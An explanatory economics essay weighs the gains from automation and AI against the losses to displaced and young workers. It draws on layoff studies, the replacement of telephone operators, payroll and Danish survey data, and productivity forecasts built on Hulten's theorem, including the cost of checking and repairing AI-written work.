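The optimists and their critics mostly agree that machines raise output, but disagree about whether workers can count on a share of it. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, a 2026 article from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technology, attacks a report in which three MIT economists call for "pro-worker AI". The report sorts technologies by their effect on the demand for human skill, and classes only those that create new tasks as good for workers without drawbacks. It gives the example of a cable-installing robot that would make electricians' expertise less valuable.

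ITIF answers, as Bastiat would have, that if a country needs fewer electricians to lay the same cable, those no longer needed can do other work, and customers who pay less can spend the difference. It points out that tractors would also have failed the MIT economists' test. It also argues that many of the jobs at risk are unpleasant, citing research that found low job satisfaction among packers, cashiers and food preparers. That is a reason to value the hours such workers gain more highly, but only if they have an income without the job.

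The reply is convincing for a robot that halves the cost of laying cable. It is weaker for one that saves 5 percent, and ITIF doesn't discuss how much a machine has to save. ITIF also judges technology by what society gains, while the MIT economists ask what happens to the demand for workers' skills. In Wicksell's example both sides would be right, because output goes up and wages go down. ITIF favours training to help displaced workers find other jobs, but this would have done little for Wicksell's labourers, who all found work again at lower pay.

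The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) agrees with ITIF that technology is not the main reason wages have grown slowly. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame deliberate policy choices that weakened unions and let the minimum wage lose value. They would protect workers from AI by giving them more bargaining power. Their argument is compatible with Huemer's point that American median wages have risen since 1979, because wages can rise and still lag behind output.

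Their criticism applies to the step in Bastiat's argument where competition forces Jacques to lower his price. A cable company with no rivals can keep the whole saving. Even where customers get the saving, the electrician's next wage depends on how many employers want him and whether he can afford to refuse a bad offer. Stronger bargaining power would help him most where the robot saves a lot, because there is more to share. If the robot saves a dollar on a $20 job, there is only a dollar to bargain over, and a higher wage for electricians would give employers more reason to buy the robot.

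## Counting what displaced workers lose

An employer who buys a robot to avoid paying an electrician's high wage saves money, but the country may be no richer. That depends on whether anybody gains what the electrician loses.

Suppose a self-employed electrician charges $40 an hour until a competitor moves to town and she has to cut her rate to $35. She loses $5 an hour and her customers gain $5. The same wiring gets done, so the $5 is a transfer and, like Jacques's six francs, cancels out in society's total, though she still has less money for rent.

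Suppose a robot puts a worker out of work for six months. She could have done other work worth $30 an hour, and she values an hour of free time at $10. Society loses $20 for every hour she spends looking for a job, or $20,000 over 1,000 hours, and nobody else gains that amount. If the layoff makes her ill, nobody gains from that either.

The electrician's skill may also no longer be needed. A mill owner considering whether to scrap an old loom counts what it would still have earned, but the buyer of the robot doesn't own the electrician's training and has little reason to count its lost value. If she ends up packing boxes, her work is worth less than it was, and if she retrains, the country goes without her work while she studies.

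### A $40 job that a machine does for $35

A worker earns $40 an hour and could earn $30 elsewhere. The $10 difference is a wage premium, which is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in the next best job. A machine can do the same job for $35 an hour, so the firm buys it and the worker moves to the $30 job. Society gains $30 worth of new work and uses up $35 worth of machine:

30 − 35 − 0 = −$5

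| Change per hour | Machine costs $35 | Machine costs $30 | Machine costs $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | +$5 | +$10 | +$15 |
| The worker | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Society | −$5 | $0 | +$5 |

The firm saves $5 because it no longer pays the worker's $10 premium. That premium is a transfer from the worker to the firm, which spends $5 of it on a machine that costs more than the hour of work it frees is worth. A machine makes society richer only if it saves the firm more than the whole premium.

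The worker would be better off offering to do the job for $34. The firm would save $6 and not use the machine, the worker would still earn $4 more than elsewhere, and the entire change would be a transfer from worker to firm. But wages often don't fall that far. A union contract may fix them, or the firm may pay extra so that people work hard and don't quit, and a pay cut would undo that.

Not every high wage includes a premium. A roofer who earns $40 for dangerous work and could earn $30 in a safe job may be equally happy with either, so losing the dangerous job would leave him no worse off. A software engineer with rare skills may earn $100 because several firms would pay her that much, so her next best job is as good as her current one.

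### Why firms automate well-paid jobs first

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose two workers could each earn $30 elsewhere, and one firm pays $40 while another pays $30. If a $35 machine could do either job, only the first firm would buy it, although society would be better off if neither did. An economy can lose its better jobs this way even if inventors never set out to replace them.

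Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that getting rid of overpaid jobs makes an economy less efficient. A firm that has to pay $40 an hour hires people only as long as another hour of work brings in at least $40, so it employs fewer people than it would at $30. An hour of work there is worth more to society than an hour at a firm that pays $30, so moving people from the first firm to the second lowers output.

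To test this on American data from 1980 to 2016, they had to infer which jobs carried premiums, because nobody records that. They used three signs: some industries and occupations pay similar workers more, people take larger pay cuts when they lose some jobs than others, and people seldom quit a good job. Groups of workers whose tasks were easier to automate moved out of high-premium jobs faster. On average, the jobs they lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than their opportunity cost, close to the example's $40 wage and $30 opportunity cost. At that premium, a machine has to save the firm at least 26 percent of the wage before society gains anything.

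Many machines evidently saved less than that. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity by 3 percent over those 36 years, but that the loss of high-premium jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the gain, leaving a net gain of between 0.3 and 1.3 percent.

This estimate depends on premiums staying fixed when a machine arrives, and on the three signs picking out premiums rather than hidden ability, since people who are better at their work would have earned more than $30 elsewhere. The weaker unions and lower minimum wage that the Economic Policy Institute blames for slow wage growth would have removed premiums even without machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that the shift was larger among workers more exposed to automation, even after allowing for changes in minimum wages. So automation probably did remove many well-paid jobs, but the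 60 to 90 percent figure is much less certain.

### Workers who cannot borrow until they find a job

A displaced worker can lose even when automation would benefit him in the long run. Suppose automation costs him $10,000 this year, while he looks for work, and brings him $11,000 next year through a better job and cheaper goods. If he can borrow $10,000 at 5 percent, he pays back $10,500 and comes out $500 ahead.

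If no bank will lend to him, he may fall behind on the rent or sell the car he needs to get to work. If he would give up $1.30 next year to have a dollar now, the $10,000 costs him the equivalent of $13,000 next year, and he is $2,000 worse off. The firm that buys the machine discounts its own costs and savings at 5 percent and has no reason to consider his.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models this problem with displaced workers who change jobs slowly and cannot borrow enough in the meantime. In the model, firms automate too fast. A government should slow them down even if it doesn't care about inequality, and doing so raises welfare by 4 percent. Slowing automation still brings important gains when the government also provides generous social insurance.

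Lending to the worker would be a more direct remedy, just as a loan would have helped the mill owner who couldn't afford a new loom. Beraja and Zorzi assume that the government can tax automation but can't fully solve the borrowing problem. Where it can, for example with wage insurance, there is less reason to slow automation. A tax on automation also delays the machines that save a lot, unless officials can tell them apart from the $35 kind.

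### Twenty years of earnings after a mass layoff

The best evidence on what displaced workers lose comes from American Social Security records. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) studied men aged 50 or younger who had worked for the same employer for at least three years. Each man had left a firm with at least 50 employees while it was cutting its workforce by 30 percent or more. Davis and von Wachter compared the men's earnings over the next twenty years with those of similar men who kept their jobs, and converted the difference to a present value using a 5 percent annual discount rate.

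In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less than they would have otherwise, and those who lost them in an expansion earned 25 percent less. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still 15 to 20 percent for men who lost their jobs in a recession and about 10 percent for the others. Most people who lose a job find another, so most of the loss comes from lower pay or shorter hours rather than time out of work.

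The table applies these losses to a clerk who earns $50,000 a year. The last column shows how much a machine that replaces the clerk would have to save each year for twenty years to cover the clerk's lost earnings.

| Unemployment rate when the job ends | Years of earnings lost | Loss on a $50,000 salary | Yearly saving that covers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $53,000 | $4,100 |
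| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $78,000 | $6,000 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $79,000 | $6,000 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $103,500 | $7,900 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $141,000 | $10,800 |

A machine that saves $8,000 a year is therefore a clear gain at the 4 percent unemployment of November 2026 and a loss in a deep slump. This is a better reason to delay automation in a slump than the doubtful theory that productivity gains shrink spending when interest rates are at zero. But the table gives averages, and the unemployment rate explains only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in losses.

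Firms may lay off their weakest workers, who would have fallen behind anyway. To check this, von Wachter and two colleagues, in an earlier study, compared everyone at firms that made mass layoffs, including people who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms. They found about the same losses. Estimated losses were about a quarter smaller when the comparison group also included people who quit or lost their jobs in smaller layoffs.

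These figures don't apply to every layoff. American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little financial hardship. Large losses are typical for people who lose a stable job they have held for years when their employer shrinks permanently.

The figures leave out health. Mature men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s died at up to twice the usual rate in the years just after, according to a study that Davis and von Wachter cite. If the higher rate persisted, it would have shortened their lives by 1 to 1.5 years. Pennsylvania's recession was unusually deep, but deaths also rose after job losses in Sweden and Norway. Health coverage there doesn't depend on having a job, so the loss of health insurance can't be the whole explanation. Other studies found that children did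 worse at school after a parent lost a job, and that a lasting fall in a father's earnings lowered his sons' later earnings.

### The telephone operators and the women who came after them

Machines have rarely replaced workers as quickly as they replaced local telephone operators. Few occupations employed more American women in 1920 than running a telephone switchboard, and no American company had more staff than the telephone company AT&T. Over the next twenty years, mechanical exchanges that let callers dial for themselves replaced most local operators in more than half of the network.

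AT&T's regional companies converted to mechanical switching one city at a time, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with local jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to compare cities before and after the change. They matched census records to family trees on a genealogy website so they could follow individual operators from one census to the next, even if the operators married and changed their names.

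The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city changed over. The table shows what happened to the women who already had these jobs and to those who reached working age later.

| | Operators when the machines arrived, ten years later | Young women who started work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Having a job | About 7 percentage points less likely for those over 25, with smaller and less certain effects for younger women | No less likely |
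| Type of work | 8 points less likely to be operators, and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation | More typists, secretaries and food service workers |

Bastiat predicted that other work would replace the lost jobs, and for the later entrants it did. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had fallen to make room for the extra workers, although wage records from the period are limited. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had left too little spending.

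The operators bore most of the loss. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs in other industries, many of them after a period of unemployment and at lower pay. Older operators had the most to lose because they were the most likely to have kept the job, while many younger women would have left anyway.

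### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

So far, AI in the United States appears to be doing the reverse, making it harder for newcomers to get hired while people already in work keep their jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP payroll records to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks language models could take on, divide them into five equal groups, and compare employment in the more exposed and less exposed occupations.

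Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 percent, which is no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

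Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in other jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

It is tempting to read this as 19 percent of young people losing their jobs. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms in November 2022, the numbers changed as follows:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 57 | 51 |
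| Other three fifths | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Exposed occupations lost about six workers and other occupations gained about four. A graduate who becomes a nursing assistant instead of a junior programmer counts twice in the 19 percent, once as a loss for exposed occupations and once as a gain for the others. But the net fall of two understates the problem, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent among people aged 35 to 40.

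Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Base pay has changed little.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent decline, and an update reported 16 percent. Those figures came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the current measure. By that measure, the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

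Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused the gap. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already moving differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Differences in education matter even more. In firms they could follow from 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap was 9 points. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

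Employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations. The gap is also larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, traces this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

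### Danish firms that use chatbots and firms that don't

The payroll study measures what AI could do in an occupation, but not whether a particular employer uses it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has that information for Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

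Two years after their release, chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people or dismiss more.

Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own version and trained people, 93 percent of workers had used one and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85 percent of users said they put the saved time into other tasks, which helps explain why their working hours didn't fall. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but they were too few to move the average.

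Young Danes in exposed occupations lost ground, as young Americans had, but the decline was no larger at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that hadn't. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

### Unemployment and the forecasts

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not risen relative to unemployment among other workers. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably in the following year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts his assessment with the forecasts of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

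Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. McCrory's figures show that this had not begun by mid-2026, but they don't prove Amodei wrong, because his forecast runs until 2030. Amodei's view has also gone back and forth. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would do much more of the remaining 10 percent, but in June he argued that lasting job losses might be part of the technology's nature.

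Older forecasts show the risk of predicting employment directly from what a machine can do. The Chicago Booth Review reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said about ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Ageing populations need more scans, and radiologists also check findings against a patient's history and sign off on reports. Those remaining tasks may not always need a person.

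### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different people. McCrory's comparison is poorly suited to finding the gap in the payroll data. American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, and a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't unemployed. Unemployment among exposed workers could therefore stay flat even if employers stopped hiring beginners.

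The Danish records also end earlier, in December 2024, whereas the American payroll gap grew by four percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026. That gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the explanation that expensive borrowing caused it.

Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison can also miss effects that reach every firm. Suppose two Danish companies each hire ten trainees a year. One adopts a chatbot and the other doesn't, but both cut hiring to eight because they expect AI to improve. AI has removed four traineeships a year, but the comparison shows no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this kind of anticipation as a weakness of studies that compare firms, and another is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. But the comparison would also show no difference if both companies had cut hiring because business was slow.

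Other evidence is mixed too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tucker of US government records, which shows similar patterns by age and industry, as well as fewer people entering entry-level jobs. They also cite tentative evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees, a pattern their own data don't show. A 2026 survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues, which Humlum and Vestergaard cite, found that most used AI but saw little effect on employment.

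Together, the studies rule out large losses up to mid-2026 for most people already in exposed jobs. AI probably accounts for some of the decline in hiring young people, because the gap is largest where people use AI to replace tasks and has kept growing, but nobody has established how much.

### What a missed first job costs

Studies of mass layoffs don't cover young people who were never hired for the jobs they would have had. Suppose a graduate would have started as a junior analyst on $60,000 a year, but AI does that work for $45,000 and the graduate takes a job at $50,000 instead. The firm saves $15,000 a year and the graduate loses $10,000, so society gains $5,000.

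The calculation changes if the junior would have learned skills on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If a year as a junior analyst teaches skills worth $8,000 more than a year in the other job, the gain of $5,000 becomes a loss of $3,000. The firm has little reason to count those skills, because an analyst it trains may take them to a competitor. If AI does the work for $5,000, society is still $37,000 better off.

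## Calculating what AI adds after the work it creates

A forecast of what AI adds to a whole country has to add up millions of such cases, most of them single tasks and not entire jobs. Most forecasters use a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simplest form it is

*gain in total factor productivity = affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving on them*

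Suppose a country produces $1,000 worth of goods a year, including $50 worth of bread, and a new oven cuts the cost of making bread by 20 percent. The same bread now costs $40 to make, which frees $10 worth of labour and materials to make something else. The country is 1 percent more productive (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01).

Hulten's theorem assumes, as Bastiat did, that the workers and other resources a machine frees will produce as much elsewhere as they cost before. The gain is smaller if the displaced bakers stay idle. It is also smaller if they earned a wage premium, because part of the $10 is then a transfer from them to their employers. The calculation is exact only for small savings, whereas AI may bring large ones.

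### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

Acemoglu (2025) used the theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to forecast AI's effect over ten years. The paper, first circulated in 2024, is still the usual starting point for arguments about the subject.

For the share of the economy, he took an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by value, and assumed that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those. That leaves 4.6 percent. For the saving, he averaged early trials in which chatbots cut the labour cost of office tasks by about 27 percent. Labour is a little over half of the cost of such tasks, so the total saving is 14.4 percent:

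0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity would therefore rise by 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise by about 1.16 percent, because businesses buy more equipment when it is more profitable.

Acemoglu then cut his estimate from 0.66 to 0.53 percent, arguing that the trials had tested easy-to-learn tasks. Later gains have to come from harder tasks, such as treating a patient with several illnesses, where the right decision depends on the circumstances and the result is hard to score.

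Some of his inputs are out of date. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, so it reflects the cost of machines that inspect images rather than chatbots. The 27 percent came from models that are now several generations old.

### The same sum with 2026 figures

Acemoglu's 20 percent includes every task exposed to AI, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites evidence that actual use lags far behind exposure in several occupations. So the best input for 2026 is people's own reports of what they use AI for.

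Every quarter the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a nationally representative sample of American adults under 65. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their results for the second quarter of 2026. In the week before the survey, 39.2 percent of employed people used generative AI for their jobs, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024. They used it during 6.3 percent of all working hours, and it saved 2.2 percent of all working hours.

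To put these figures into the formula, take 100 hours of work. Without AI, the same work would have taken 102.2 hours. The 6.3 hours that people worked with AI would have been 8.5, so AI-assisted work makes up 8.3 percent of the total and AI saves 26 percent of the time it would take. Multiplying by the same labour share as Acemoglu (about 0.535) gives

0.083 × 0.26 × 0.535 = 0.0115

or 1.15 percent. By workers' own account, then, AI has already saved well over one and a half times as much as Acemoglu expected by the mid-2030s.

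The saving on each task has hardly changed from his 27 percent. In early 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that users saved 5.4 percent of their hours (*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*). Dividing the newest 2.2 percent among the 39.2 percent who use AI gives 5.6 percent per user, so nearly all the growth in the total saving has come from more people using AI. That is surprising given how much the models have improved. One possible reason is that many people still use them for the same short tasks.

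The table shows how far the result moves when the inputs do.

| Inputs | Share of work affected | Labour saved on it | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, after ten years | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Reported use in mid-2026 | 8.3% | 26% | 1.15% |
| All exposed tasks | 20% | 27% | 2.9% |
| All exposed tasks, much better AI | 20% | 64% | 6.8% |

The 64 percent comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time they needed for a task by 8 percent. If that continues, halfway through the decade the average worker will get 175 percent more done per hour than without AI. The paper puts the 175 percent and a fifth of the economy's tasks into Hulten's formula, which gives a gain of about 20 percent.

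But someone who gets 175 percent more done works 2.75 times as fast and so saves 64 percent of the time (1 − 1 ÷ 2.75). A saving can't exceed 100 percent of the cost. With a saving of 64 percent, the gain is about 7 percent if people want the same amount of this work as before, and about 11 percent if they keep spending the same amount on it and so get much more of it. A gain of 20 percent would require something more, such as AI spreading to tasks outside the exposed fifth.

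### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Anthropic applied the theorem to 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By its estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy adopted AI for such tasks within ten years, American labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. That corresponds to about 1.1 points a year of total factor productivity growth, some sixteen times Acemoglu's figure.

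Claude's estimates of its own usefulness need some outside check. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, Claude ranked the tasks by length slightly less accurately than the developers had (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). This gives some support to the 90-minute estimate, but not to the estimate of time with AI, because a conversation doesn't show what the user did afterwards.

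Claude also fails at some tasks, and Anthropic found in a later report that it succeeds less often on longer ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that counting the failures lowered the 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2. The figure falls further if the parts of a job that AI can't speed up limit how fast the whole job gets done. A lawyer who drafts contracts five times as fast still has to wait for the other side to reply.

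Other forecasts are lower than these or fall between them. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists several, including one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and uses a deliberately cautious 0.265 percent over a decade in its own model.

| Forecast | Extra growth, percentage points a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* | 0.03 | total factor productivity |
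| Acemoglu | 0.05–0.07 | total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | total factor productivity |
| Anthropic, counting failures | 1.0–1.2 | labour productivity |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.8 | labour productivity |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | about 1.8 | total factor productivity |

Forecasters who use the same formula disagree mainly about how much of the economy will use AI. Acemoglu expects businesses to use it for less than a quarter of the tasks where it could help, while Anthropic's calculation assumes everyone will use it for the tasks some Claude users already use it for. Their estimates of the savings per task differ by a factor of three, but this matters less. Survey evidence supports a figure above Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, which use has already passed, but someone who uses AI weekly for help with a few emails is still far from Anthropic's assumption.

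### New products and faster research

Hulten's formula starts from a list of tasks that people already do. Somebody using it in 1890 to value the motor car would have counted the savings on carriage journeys but missed the suburbs, supermarkets and driving lessons that followed. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reviews work by the economist Tania Babina and colleagues, who found that firms that invested in AI grew faster mainly because they developed new products, although the gains were concentrated among large firms. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers who use AI try more new libraries (packages of ready-made code) and new combinations of them, which suggests they are adding functions they would not otherwise have built.

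Acemoglu also leaves out improvements to work that machines already do. Banks have used software to screen card payments for fraud for decades, and a better model catches more fraud without replacing anyone. He considers these gains small because generative AI is good at different tasks from earlier software. But banks, factories and search engines use the same technology that generative AI is built on. Electric motors also greatly raised output in factories that steam had already mechanised.

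Leaving out research could matter most. Suppose total factor productivity would otherwise grow by 0.8 percent a year, and AI makes research productive enough to raise that rate by a tenth, to 0.88 percent. After ten years the economy would be about 0.8 percent more productive than it would otherwise have been, which is more than Acemoglu's entire estimate. He set research aside because he thought large scientific advances were unlikely within ten years. That is harder to defend now that AI systems produce their own research results, though a discovery may still take many years to reach a factory or a clinic.

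Hulten's formula is a sound way to value cheaper versions of existing work, but AI could add more than the formula estimates. It could also add less, because AI makes new work necessary.

### Sixty minutes saved and fifteen gained

Suppose Anna uses AI to write a report and finishes the draft 60 minutes sooner than she would have by hand. She spends 25 minutes checking its figures and references. She misses some errors, and her colleague Ben spends 20 minutes repairing them:

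60 − 25 − 20 = 15 minutes

The checking and the repairs are induced work, and they use up three-quarters of the saving. Someone who looks only at the conversation with the AI sees a saving of 60 minutes. Anna sees 35 minutes, and she may never hear about Ben's 20 minutes, much as Jacques's neighbours never heard about the shoemaker.

Minutes are also worth different amounts. If Anna earns $30 an hour and Ben earns $60, the account in dollars is

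30 − 12.50 − 20 = −$2.50

Her company has lost money on a report that took fifteen minutes less of its employees' time.

Checking is worth doing whenever it prevents more work than it takes. If Ben would have needed 50 minutes to repair an unchecked report, Anna's 25 minutes of checking saved him 30. People also make errors when they write reports without AI. If Ben would have spent 10 minutes correcting Anna's own draft, AI added only 10 of his 20 minutes, and the gain is 25 minutes instead of 15.

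Anthropic acknowledges that its study leaves out checking and later revision. In one of its examples, people take 11 minutes to finish curriculum planning that would take a teacher four and a half hours, a saving of 96 percent. If a teacher then spends an hour and a half adapting the plan to her class, the saving falls to 63 percent. That is still a large gain, but it shows why the highest estimates are most sensitive to the omission.

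The American survey probably already allows for the user's own checking. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask AI users how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Anna would presumably answer 35 minutes. If counting colleagues' repairs reduced everyone's savings in the same proportion as hers, the 2.2 percent of hours saved would fall to 0.9 percent, and the 1.15 percent gain in total factor productivity would fall to 0.5 percent. Nobody knows the true proportion for the whole economy, so these figures only show roughly how much could depend on it.

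### Trials and surveys of time saved

Randomised trials measure how much time AI saves, so they don't rely on people's guesses. Anthropic lists trials that found time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and others in which AI made people slower.

The best-known example of a slowdown is a 2025 trial by METR, an American organisation that measures what AI can do. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had expected to be 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed they had been 20 percent faster. Much of their extra time went on prompting, waiting and correcting code that was nearly right.

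That trial tested early-2025 tools on programmers who needed little help. When METR repeated it with newer tools, it reported in February 2026 that the returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR thinks this result understates the benefit, because by then many programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI. The first trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

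Surveys have that weakness, but they cover far more kinds of work.

| Survey | People asked | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 9,000 workers at about 100 organisations that use its products | 40 to 60 minutes a day for many of them |
| Section, autumn 2025 | 5,000 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and Canada | 4 hours a week or less for 68% of AI users |
| Bick and colleagues, 2026 | a national sample of American workers | 2.2% of all hours, or about 2¼ hours a week per AI user |
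| Danish study, 2024 | workers in eleven occupations | 2.8% of working hours, or about an hour a week |

The first row comes from Asianet Newsable, the second from EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday* and the last from *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). The weekly figures assume a 40-hour week for the American sample and a 37-hour week for the Danes. OpenAI's figure is the highest, as one would expect from a seller asking its own customers, but at three to five hours a week it isn't far from what Section's respondents said. Nearly a third of users in Section's survey reported saving more than four hours. A small group saves a great deal, which the averages don't show.

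*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation between the time workers said AI saved them and any increase they reported in what they produced. They mostly used the time for breaks and other tasks. This contradicts the assumption in Hulten's theorem that the freed labour goes on to produce as much as it cost.

If Anna takes her saved fifteen minutes as a break and values that time at a third of her $30 an hour, society gains $2.50 instead of $7.50, and GDP doesn't change. If AI takes over the part of the job she enjoyed, she may also spend the saved time on work she likes less, which the paper finds can offset some of the benefit.

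### Poor work that colleagues have to repair

Some AI-written work looks finished but gives the recipient little to build on, such as a long summary that leaves out the decision it was supposed to explain. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp called this "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review*. Of the 1,150 full-time American employees they surveyed, 40 percent said they had received some in the previous month. Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each person affected.

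These figures show how often bad work can occur before AI stops saving time. Anna saves 35 minutes per report after checking it. If each bad report takes up 116 minutes of a colleague's time, the savings disappear when about 30 percent of her reports are bad (35 ÷ 116).

The cost also looks large compared with the national savings. Paying $186 a month for 40 percent of employees averages about $74 a month across all employees. If an employee earns $60,000 a year and saves 2.2 percent of her hours, the time she saves is worth about $110 a month, so the cost would cancel about two-thirds of the saving.

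That share is more likely to be too high than too low. Office workers use AI more than the average American worker, so their savings are larger than 2.2 percent. The respondents judged for themselves whether a colleague had used AI and how long the repair had taken. The survey also did not compare these losses with the time lost to useless memos before chatbots existed, and only the increase counts against AI. It does show that the loss is common and falls on someone other than the person who reports the time saved.

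### Computer attack and defence

Criminals can use AI to write convincing messages and find weaknesses in software, so their targets spend more on security. Suppose a bank saves $10 million a year by using AI in its offices. Because attackers also use AI, it spends $3 million more a year on security and loses $1 million more to theft. Its net gain is $6 million a year.

For society, the stolen million is a transfer, like Jacques's six francs, though few people would weigh the thief's gain equally. The $3 million is labour and equipment that would otherwise have made something else. The thieves' time is also a loss if they could have done useful work, say worth $500,000:

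10 − 3 − 0.5 = +$6.5 million

If the attackers also wipe the bank's records, the cost of the lost records counts as destruction. GDP is a poor guide to any of this, because security software that the bank buys outright counts as investment, but a monthly subscription counts as an input, like a shop guard's work.

AI can also make defence cheaper by finding the flaws in a program before its release. The bank may then need fewer people to guard against attacks, and the $3 million cost could become a saving. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is still unclear, partly because even one machine without the repair can let an attacker in.

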